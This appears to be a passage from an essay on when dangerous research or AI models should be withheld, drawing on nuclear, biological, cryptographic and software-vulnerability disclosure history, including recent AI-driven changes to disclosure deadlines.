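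An Anthropic spokesperson put the hardest objection to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Thieves may steal the weights, and the company may keep using the model. Refusing a release also deprives everyone else of the model's benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can read the proof but cannot use that version on their own problems. Some people therefore suggest that companies keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders narrower products for fields such as science and mathematics.

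### Where the views part

These positions, and the older philosophical ones, differ on four main questions:

- Is releasing a model like publishing a paper? If so, the free-speech tradition requires a strong reason to stop it. If a model is more like a machine, Douglas's comparison with arms manufacturers fits better, especially under controlled access, where the developer can turn customers away.
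- Can anyone predict misuse well enough to act on the prediction? The open letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Raman and colleagues want limits in place before any harm occurs. Philosophers who weigh expected benefits and harms disagree in a similar way with those who favour strong precaution.
- Whom does withholding delay? It is easier to justify if it holds back attackers while defenders prepare. If attackers can soon get a similar model elsewhere, it may mostly hold back honest users.
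- Who may decide? Open weights leave most decisions to users, and controlled access leaves them to developers unless someone regulates them. Newman and colleagues want independent bodies to help set the limits, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block a release. Schauer's warning that officials exaggerate the dangers of speech counts against giving them that power, while Kitcher's position allows a developer to have a duty to withhold a model even if a ban would be wrong.

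## How physics and biology have withheld findings

Physicists and biologists have had to decide many times whether to withhold work that others might misuse. Their decisions provide evidence on whether people can foresee misuse correctly and whether withholding work prevents or delays it. The table lists the main cases in which someone withheld a finding or considered doing so.

| Finding | What people withheld | Who withheld it | For how long |
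|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | Two papers from Columbia University | The authors | About three weeks |
| Fission research, from 1940 | Papers of possible military use | Authors and editors, advised by a committee of scientists | About five years for the plutonium papers |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | The technical passages | A US court, at the government's request | About six months |
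| Mousepox, 2001 | Nothing | Nobody | No delay |
| 1918 influenza virus, 2005 | Nothing, after an official review | Nobody | No lasting delay |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | Both papers, after a request to redact them | Authors and journals | Four to six months after the request |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | The genetic sequence | The authors, with the journal's agreement | Just over a year |
| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | Some data and code | The authors, with the journal's agreement | No fixed end |

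### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In December 1938 two chemists in Germany found the first evidence of nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits after a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, it would start a chain reaction, which could be used in a power station or perhaps a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart describes Szilard's 1935 proposal that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Szilard expected that many people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists did not take him seriously. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was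 then considering.

After the discovery of fission, Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, about keeping the research secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

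By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists and a group in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie had each found that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to have the journal hold the papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority.

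On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep the secret, but he went along with the attempt.

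Joliot-Curie refused, partly because he believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group also had practical reasons. They thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they needed to publish first to raise money for developing it. They doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. They also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American press release had also made it seem that a Washington laboratory had already announced the French result. The official US history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to a letter that an American group had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement.

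The refusal ended the scheme, and Columbia released its papers. On 22 April the French group published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. A British physicist decided to warn his government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office. A week after the paper appeared, German scholars met to establish the Uranium Club, a committee to coordinate fission research, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*.

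Szilard was therefore right that publication would attract the interest of the government he feared most. His prediction would have been hard to defend at the time, because Bohr, Fermi and the French thought that a bomb would need tonnes of natural uranium and would be many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about that design but wrongly assumed it was the only one, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily, and nobody had discovered plutonium.

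### The papers physicists held back

War made secrecy much easier to accept. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper in which he concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. He recognised that withholding papers would hurt young physicists more than famous ones, and suggested that a government committee on uranium set up a fund to compensate them. The committee left the whole matter to the scientists.

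Two other unpublished results from that spring probably mattered more. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, which made it suitable for the kind of reactor physicists were planning. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he kept it quiet after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him too. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, predicted that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had not realised how useful his idea would be to a bomb-maker, and he delayed his paper at Szilard's request.

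In June 1940, however, the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Californian physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting the first step of the process that Turner had predicted. They had not connected their work with fission. Their case shows why an author's own judgement may be a poor safeguard. They could have learned from Turner's paper why their own was sensitive, but he was withholding it.

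Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, was already organising a review of such papers through the National Research Council, a scientific body independent of the government. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to a small group of physicists and then told the editors whether to publish. He promised that authors would eventually receive credit, with the original date of their work. The arrangement was voluntary, and Smyth judged it very successful. It was still nominally in force in June 1945, although by then most physicists were doing war work and had few papers to submit.

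Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who led nuclear research at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also needed only American scientists to agree. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, so a few people could stop most of them.

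Nobody had decided when the withheld papers would be published. In January and March 1941, the journal received two papers on the discovery of plutonium. The government published the main facts in the Smyth Report just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the papers did not appear until about eight months later, in April 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes letters in which Tate asked colleagues whether he could release them. He believed that the report had already revealed everything important in them. Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed that further delay would serve "no useful purpose" and would harm research, but he worried about public fear of spies.

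### What Germany and the Soviet Union learned anyway

The strongest evidence that withholding results worked concerns carbon. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. If Fermi and Anderson had published their measurements, the Germans might have discovered their mistake. Weart thinks that discovery could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

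Germany's failure to build a bomb had other causes, so it is hard to say how much the physicists' silence contributed. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, the historian David Holloway says that German scientists were divided and that the best known of them, Werner Heisenberg, asked the armaments minister for very little money. Even with the correct figure for carbon's neutron absorption, Germany might not have built a bomb during the war.

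Physicists were less successful at keeping findings from the Soviet Union. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, wondered whether to publish a paper on calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, and did so in 1940. Two Soviet physicists relied on it for their own calculations. The German invasion of June 1941 then halted most Soviet work on fission.

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that articles on uranium had disappeared from foreign journals. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded, correctly, that other countries had classified the research because they were trying to build an atomic bomb. He wrote to leading scientists, officials and eventually Stalin, urging them to restart Soviet research. The Americans had done little to hide that they were withholding research. TIME reported during the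 war that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* was appearing half as often because it had so little new research it could print.

People often exaggerate the effect of Flerov's letters, the classic example of an attention hazard. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin saw the one addressed to him. Spies provided much better information. A Soviet agent obtained a British report on whether a bomb was feasible, and the report reached Moscow in October 1941. The security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trick, and Stalin did not order a research project until September 1942. Stalin made the bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, followed an American design that spies had supplied. Flerov's inference shows that silence can reveal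 a secret, but the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb without his inference.

Selgelid (2009) explains in *Governance of dual-use research* that Szilard had hoped secrecy would help prevent people from making and using atomic weapons. The secrecy may have slowed Germany, but scientists in the United States still had access to the withheld results, and the United States built the bomb and used it on Japan. People who withhold a finding from an enemy also need to consider what their own government will do with it.

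### The hydrogen bomb article

After the war, secrecy about nuclear weapons no longer depended on scientists' consent. US law let the government ask a court to stop people from disclosing restricted nuclear data, and officials argued that the law covered even information people had worked out from public sources. In 1950 officials persuaded *Scientific American* to change an article on the hydrogen bomb and burn 3,000 copies it had already printed.

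In 1979 the US government sued *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, to stop it from publishing an article by Howard Morland on the basic design of a hydrogen bomb. Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the design by visiting weapons plants, interviewing officials and reading public sources. He wanted to show that official secrecy was preventing an informed debate about nuclear weapons.

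In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the technical passages in a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. He also doubted that the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. His reasoning is close to Scanlon's distinction between giving people reasons to act and giving them the means.

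Warren's main argument was a "disparity of risk". Someone could later correct the mistake if he wrongly banned the article, but wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war, which nobody could undo. As with other strong precautionary rules, this argument depends almost entirely on how bad the worst case is, and Warren did not estimate how likely the article was to cause it.

The ban also drew attention to the information it was meant to hide. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that official statements in the case had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely correct, which readers could not otherwise have known. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter describing his own, less accurate version of the design. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter in September, and the government dropped the case. The magazine published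 Morland's article that November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

No public evidence shows that any country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb. Warren may have overestimated the danger, or the industrial obstacles he described may have been enough to stop anyone from doing so. The ban delayed publication by only about half a year and made the article's contents more credible.

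The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle the dispute outside court. It also warned that genetic engineering might one day both reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish and raise questions that the public needed to discuss.

### Mousepox and the 1918 influenza virus

Australian researchers altered a mousepox virus, hoping to control mouse plagues by making the animals sterile. The altered virus instead killed mice that vaccination or natural resistance should have protected. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that someone could make a smallpox virus that defeated the vaccine. The researchers nevertheless published their work in full in the *Journal of Virology* in 2001.

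There is no public record of anyone using the result in an attack, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that publication raised the chance of an attack by one in 2,000 each year. There would still be about a 99% chance of no attack resulting from publication in 25 years. A long period without such an attack can rule out a high risk, but it cannot distinguish a negligible risk from one that is small but unacceptable.

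Selgelid points out that the mousepox researchers could not have assessed the risk properly, because they understood the science but lacked the information that mattered most for predicting misuse. An attacker would first have needed smallpox, which no longer exists in nature. How likely an attacker was to get it depended on whether anyone had obtained samples from places such as old Soviet weapons stockpiles. If anyone knew, it was the intelligence services, whose information is classified.

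In 2003 a group of journal editors and authors agreed that journals should screen papers for security risks and change or reject a paper if the harm of publishing it outweighed the benefits. Two years later, scientists reported in *Science* that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed 20 to 100 million people in 1918 and 1919. NSABB, the biosecurity advisory board the US government had created the year before, reviewed the paper and voted unanimously for publication. The journal's editor-in-chief later wrote that he would have published it even if the board had voted against publication.

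Supporters of publication argued that the 1918 flu virus could help scientists develop drugs and vaccines, and that other laboratories needed the methods to check the work. The research has had some benefits. In 2010, for example, scientists reported that the vaccine for the 2009 swine flu pandemic protected mice against the 1918 virus, which suggested that the virus would be less dangerous to a population with recent immunity. This finding does not show that everyone needed the full methods, because only a few secure laboratories do such experiments.

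### The H5N1 papers

NSABB took a different view of the H5N1 experiments by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka. In December 2011, on the board's unanimous advice, the US government asked the researchers and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board feared that a flu virus able to spread between people could cause a catastrophe. Evans notes that 59% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though mild cases may have gone unrecorded.

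The authors and journals held the papers back, on the understanding that officials would find a way to give the details to people who needed them. US officials had trouble devising one because export-control law made it hard to share restricted information with foreigners, and freedom-of-information law made it hard to keep that information from everyone else. Fouchier had already announced his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so redaction could hide his method but not that the experiment had worked.

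In February 2012 experts meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The following month NSABB examined revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, once he had made further changes.

The board gave several reasons for changing its mind:

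- The revised papers did not appear to give anyone an immediate means of endangering the public.
- New evidence suggested that knowing the relevant mutations could help health officials monitor natural viruses.
- Countries share flu samples and data on the understanding that others will share in return, and secrecy might damage this cooperation.

Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, as many people had believed from early reports that they had. The board had therefore based its first judgement partly on incomplete information about the danger. But the reversal did not show that the risk was small. Six members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and board member Michael Osterholm complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

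The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export and required him to obtain a licence before sending it to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

Scientists have since checked H5N1 samples for the mutations described in the papers, including after the virus spread among American dairy cattle in 2024. The value of these checks is disputed. Evans points out that a mutation can have different, even opposite, effects in different flu strains, and that a natural pandemic virus might not have the mutations found in the laboratory. Nobody is known to have misused the papers. The delay of a few months gave reviewers time to correct their understanding of the experiments and led to new US rules for reviewing dual-use research before it began. The delay did not produce a vaccine or a system for restricted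 sharing.

### A toxin that existing medicine could treat

The botulinum case of 2013 looked better suited to redaction because the delay had a clear endpoint. Researchers at California's public health department had found a supposedly new toxin in a sample from a baby with botulism. They thought no available antitoxin worked against it, so they planned to withhold its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment.

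The prediction was wrong. Other scientists later found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin could neutralise it. Government scientists published the bacterium's genome in December 2014, just over a year after the first report.

The researchers' mistake was understandable, and a short delay was a modest precaution against a poison that seemed untreatable. But withholding also made the mistake harder to find. Scientists elsewhere could not compare the sequence with those of known toxins, and some had difficulty obtaining the bacterium to test it. It would have been better to give the sequence and the bacterium quickly to a few independent laboratories, which could have tested existing antitoxins while the sequence stayed unpublished.

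### From reviewing papers to controlling experiments

The US government has moved from deciding what scientists may publish to deciding which experiments they may do. The change makes sense after the H5N1 studies, when reviewers had to consider hiding results that already existed. In 2014 the government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a new review process. In May 2024 it issued a broader policy, which was due to take effect a year later.

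On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. *Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also told agencies to suspend funding for such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for life-science research for up to five years.

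The order's list of worrying outcomes covers most of the earlier controversies. It includes making a vaccine less effective, as in the mousepox experiment; making a pathogen spread more easily, as in the H5N1 experiments; and recreating an extinct pathogen, as with the 1918 virus. To fall under the order, the research must also be capable of causing significant harm to society.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Meanwhile, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Critics objected that many of these posed little risk of a pandemic. Stopping an experiment avoids having to hide its result, but misuse is even harder to predict at that stage because nobody yet knows what the result will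 be, and it may be a surprise, as it was for the mousepox researchers. The order also works mainly through federal funding, so it has less effect on privately funded research, for which it asked officials to propose separate controls.

### Restricted access to biological data

A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 shows how researchers can share sensitive results without publishing everything. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some of this software missed them. They tested the designs only on computers.

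Before publishing, the researchers privately told the software's developers about the problem and helped them improve the software. After the changes, it caught about 97% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. The paper explains the problem and the repair, but anyone who wants the sensitive data and code must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Switzerland. IBBIS checks applicants' identity and purpose, more strictly for more hazardous material, and those it approves must agree to conditions on use.

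This arrangement deals with some of the problems in earlier cases. Before the paper came out, the researchers had a system for sharing restricted details, which the officials in the H5N1 case did not. They also funded the system and provided a way to relax the restrictions later, neither of which the physicists of 1940 had done. Independent scientists can still check the work if IBBIS approves them first.

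Restricting the data makes misuse harder but not impossible, because the AI tools were already public and an approved user could leak a copy. Better screening protects people more directly than secrecy, but only if DNA companies use it, and some do not screen their orders. Under the same executive order of May 2025, officials had to revise the US screening rules within 90 days, and they missed that deadline as well.

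### Publicising the danger of mirror life

Scientists sometimes decide that a warning will prevent more harm than silence. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same forms for its main building blocks, such as proteins and DNA. A *mirror* bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Immune systems recognise many bacteria by the shape of their molecules and might fail to stop mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria under control might fail too, so mirror bacteria could spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had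 hoped to create mirror cells but had changed their minds. The group published a technical report of about 300 pages so that other scientists could examine its reasoning.

The warning about mirror bacteria might interest someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Its authors could reasonably accept that risk because they thought that creating a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a large research effort, so a malicious reader would still have most of the work to do. The people most likely to succeed first were legitimate scientists, who might have continued if nobody had explained the danger.

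A team in New York built a poliovirus from scratch and published the result in 2002. According to Selgelid, they said they had done so to warn people that terrorists might not need a natural virus. The mirror-life scientists, by contrast, gave their warning before anyone had made the organism, when funders could still refuse to pay for the research and scientists could still choose other projects.

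It is too early to know whether mirror organisms would be as dangerous as some scientists have warned. Others think the threat is more remote and worry that broad restrictions would hold back useful chemistry. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", the paper that gave the warning, supported continued research on these molecules, since a drug made from them cannot reproduce, but asked funders to refuse support for work aimed at creating a whole mirror organism.

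## How cryptography and software security time their disclosures

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it called the plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. People who want AI research published in full often borrow the idea from cryptography that secrecy is a poor foundation for security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against assuming that lessons from these fields apply to AI.

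### The dispute over public cryptography

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government, employed most of the country's experts on codes. That began to change in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. A year later three researchers at MIT found a practical way to do it. Banks could use such methods to protect payments, but foreign governments could also use them to protect messages the NSA wanted to read.

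In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned the IEEE, a professional society for electrical engineers, in a letter that its members might break arms-export rules by publishing work on cryptography or presenting it at international meetings. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers thought a long court case would harm Hellman's graduate students more than him, so he presented two papers in their place that October and was not prosecuted.

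The government could also put secrecy orders on patent applications. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who had designed a cipher device, and he risked prison for discussing his invention. Officials withdrew the order within about two months, after protests. The Justice Department's lawyers had meanwhile advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their ideas.

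The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement with the universities. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary review, in which researchers would send the NSA their papers before publication and the agency could ask for changes or a delay. Authors who disagreed could take the dispute to an advisory committee, but they were free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that it needed any such restraint.

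Some researchers took part, but the system lapsed during the 1980s. It resembled Gregory Breit's review of fission papers in 1940 but lacked the conditions that had helped Breit. The country was at peace, no single editor handled most of the papers, many cryptographers worked abroad, and businesses wanted the results. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but someone with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

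Public-key cryptography now protects online payments and private messages. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much intelligence they lost because of it, so the benefits of publishing it are better documented than the harms. Withholding publication would not have kept the idea secret for long. Mathematicians working for the British government had discovered the main methods by 1974, and academics reached the same results within about three years, even though the British work stayed secret until 1997.

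### What Kerckhoffs's principle does and does not imply

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but it may need years to replace a whole system. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for mistakes before an enemy exploits them. Cryptographers therefore distrust systems that are safe only while nobody knows how they work.

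The principle is advice to designers, and it assumes they can confine secrecy to one small part that is easy to change. Biology has no such part, so if someone publishes a way to evade a vaccine, doctors cannot respond by replacing people's immune systems.

Kerckhoffs's principle also does not imply that revealing a flaw in a system people already use is harmless. In an example from Shevlane and Dafoe, a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The locks were badly designed by Kerckhoffs's standard, but landlords could fix the problem only by buying new ones.

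### From private report to installed patch

Software is easier to repair than locks, and security researchers have built their practice around this. Coordinated disclosure usually has five steps:

1. A researcher privately sends the software's maintainers a description of the flaw, often with a demonstration.
2. The two sides agree on a date for publication, or the researcher sets one. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to reply quickly but promise only what they can deliver.
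3. The maintainers write and test a patch. They may send it early to companies that distribute the software, under an *embargo*, an agreement to say nothing until a set time.
4. The maintainers release the patch with a public notice describing the flaw and its severity.
5. Users install the patch.

Willis (2025), of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, points out that a flaw is fixed only when people have the update on their own devices. Until then, users remain exposed, and attackers compare the patched code with the old code to find the flaw.

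For more than a decade, Google's researchers let the software's maker, or *vendor*, decide when to publish details of a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). These delays were more serious because attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers. Project Zero therefore gave vendors 90 days, after which it published the details even if no fix existed.

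By July 2025 the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures show that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made vendors faster, because they also had other reasons to improve during those years.

### How long the delay should be

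A disclosure deadline that is too short exposes users before a patch is ready, and one that is too long removes the pressure on the vendor to write it. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models this trade-off. In the model, a coordinator acting for the public decides when to disclose a flaw, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Working faster raises the vendor's costs, while delay raises users' losses. Because the vendor bears only part of those losses, it typically takes longer than would be best for society. The coordinator can bring the patch forward by setting an earlier disclosure date.

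In this example with invented numbers, a patch released on day *t* costs the vendor 8,100/*t* units, so halving the time doubles the cost. Users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret, because some attackers may have found it, and 16 units a day while it is public and unpatched. The vendor counts only a quarter of these losses and releases the patch on the day that minimizes the sum of that quarter and its own cost.

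| Deadline | Patch released | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 180 | 45 | 180 | 225 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | 180 | 45 | 225 |
| 30 days | Day 45 | 180 | 270 | 450 |
| Immediate publication | Day 45 | 180 | 720 | 900 |

A 90-day deadline is best in this case. The vendor would miss a 30-day deadline rather than pay for a faster patch, which would leave users exposed for 15 days to anyone who has read the report.

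The example assumes that every patch is complete and that users install it at once. Arora, Telang and Xu also let patch quality vary, and found that giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch. Some coordinators have used deadlines to discourage bad patches. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, generally allowed 120 days. In 2022 it cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that bypassed an earlier patch, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

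### How AI has shortened the deadlines

AI now finds software flaws in large numbers. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing verified at least 129,000 of them between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Two of the main organisations that report flaws responded in November by announcing shorter disclosure deadlines.

Project Zero used to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing details of a bug, to give users time to install the patch. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that the team has dropped this wait and now publishes 90 days after reporting a bug, whether or not there is a patch. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

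Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. It will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details, and will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software used in critical infrastructure.

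The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* and Google's *Expanding Transparency* both argue that a flaw no longer stays private for long. In the first, the security researcher Himanshu Anand describes reporting a flaw in an online shop and learning that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Google says it receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Some of that increase may come from more people sending in reports, but attackers can use the same tools as the people who report flaws. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, goes further and treats any reported flaw that was found with AI as already public, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

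AI also helps people turn a patch into an attack. Anand did this in 30 minutes for a widely used web framework, a job that used to take experienced engineers days. Project Zero therefore thinks that holding back the details for a month after a patch mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy.

In the invented example, if attackers get better at finding flaws and users lose 4 units a day before publication instead of 1, the best deadline falls from 90 days to 45. A 30-day deadline would still do more harm than good, because the vendor would still not patch until day 45. Thirty days becomes the best choice only if AI also reduces the burden of patching in *t* days from 8,100/*t* units to 3,600/*t*.

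It is clearer that finding flaws has sped up than that repairing them has. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will "burn out and give up". Project Zero's own experience gives these doubts some support. It tried a flat 90-day deadline in 2020, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google to Delay Publishing Vulnerability Details for 30 Days* quotes Willis admitting that patches had not arrived significantly faster.

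Project Zero also used to argue that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm, because anyone skilled enough to turn its reports into a working attack could find other flaws themselves. AI weakens that argument, because if a model can do most of that work, publishing a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed by the deadline is more dangerous than it used to be. But keeping the flaw secret also protects users less than it did.

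Project Zero ignores a flaw's severity when it sets deadlines, on the grounds that attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. But there is good reason to want serious flaws patched sooner, because they do more damage each day that attackers can use them, and Anthropic's two deadlines reflect this.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. An outside audit in 2024 found that PHP could mishandle data when it ran out of memory. Its cleanup code might treat half-built data as complete, which an attacker could exploit to run commands on the server. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). PHP's maintainers did not at first see the problem as urgent, disagreed about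 the best fix, and repeatedly put the work aside.

On 30 July 2026 Calif, a security firm, began a new audit with OpenAI's tools. On 11 August it reported a way to take over a server without a password, and OpenAI's own researchers reported the same underlying fault that day. Another firm, Wiz, began its own investigation on 19 August and sent PHP its findings five days later, as Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* recounts. Calif was working with OpenAI, so their same-day reports are weak evidence of independent discovery. Wiz's report is stronger evidence. The three teams, all using AI, found a practical attack within about two weeks, after people had failed to find one for two years.

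The maintainers had to make major changes to PHP's core and planned to release the patch on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report and well within a 90-day deadline. Under a strict 30-day deadline, the details would have been public on 10 September with no patch available. That deadline might have hurried the maintainers, but they were already treating the flaw as their top priority and were afraid of releasing a faulty patch.

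The embargo held until the afternoon of 20 October, when the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online without technical details. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that one of the people who posted them was a consultant who wanted to warn other PHP users and had heard that there was no embargo. The PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour after the foundation announced the change, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. *PHP2Shell*, by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly, reports that tools named after the flaw began scanning websites about eight hours later.

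Then Chainguard, a software supplier, released patched versions more than six hours early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, told critics that he had consulted other researchers first and had released the fix to everyone, not only to customers. His decision protected people who could install the patch immediately, but it let attackers study the patch while most users were still waiting for theirs. This is a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because one member of a group could end the delay for all of them.

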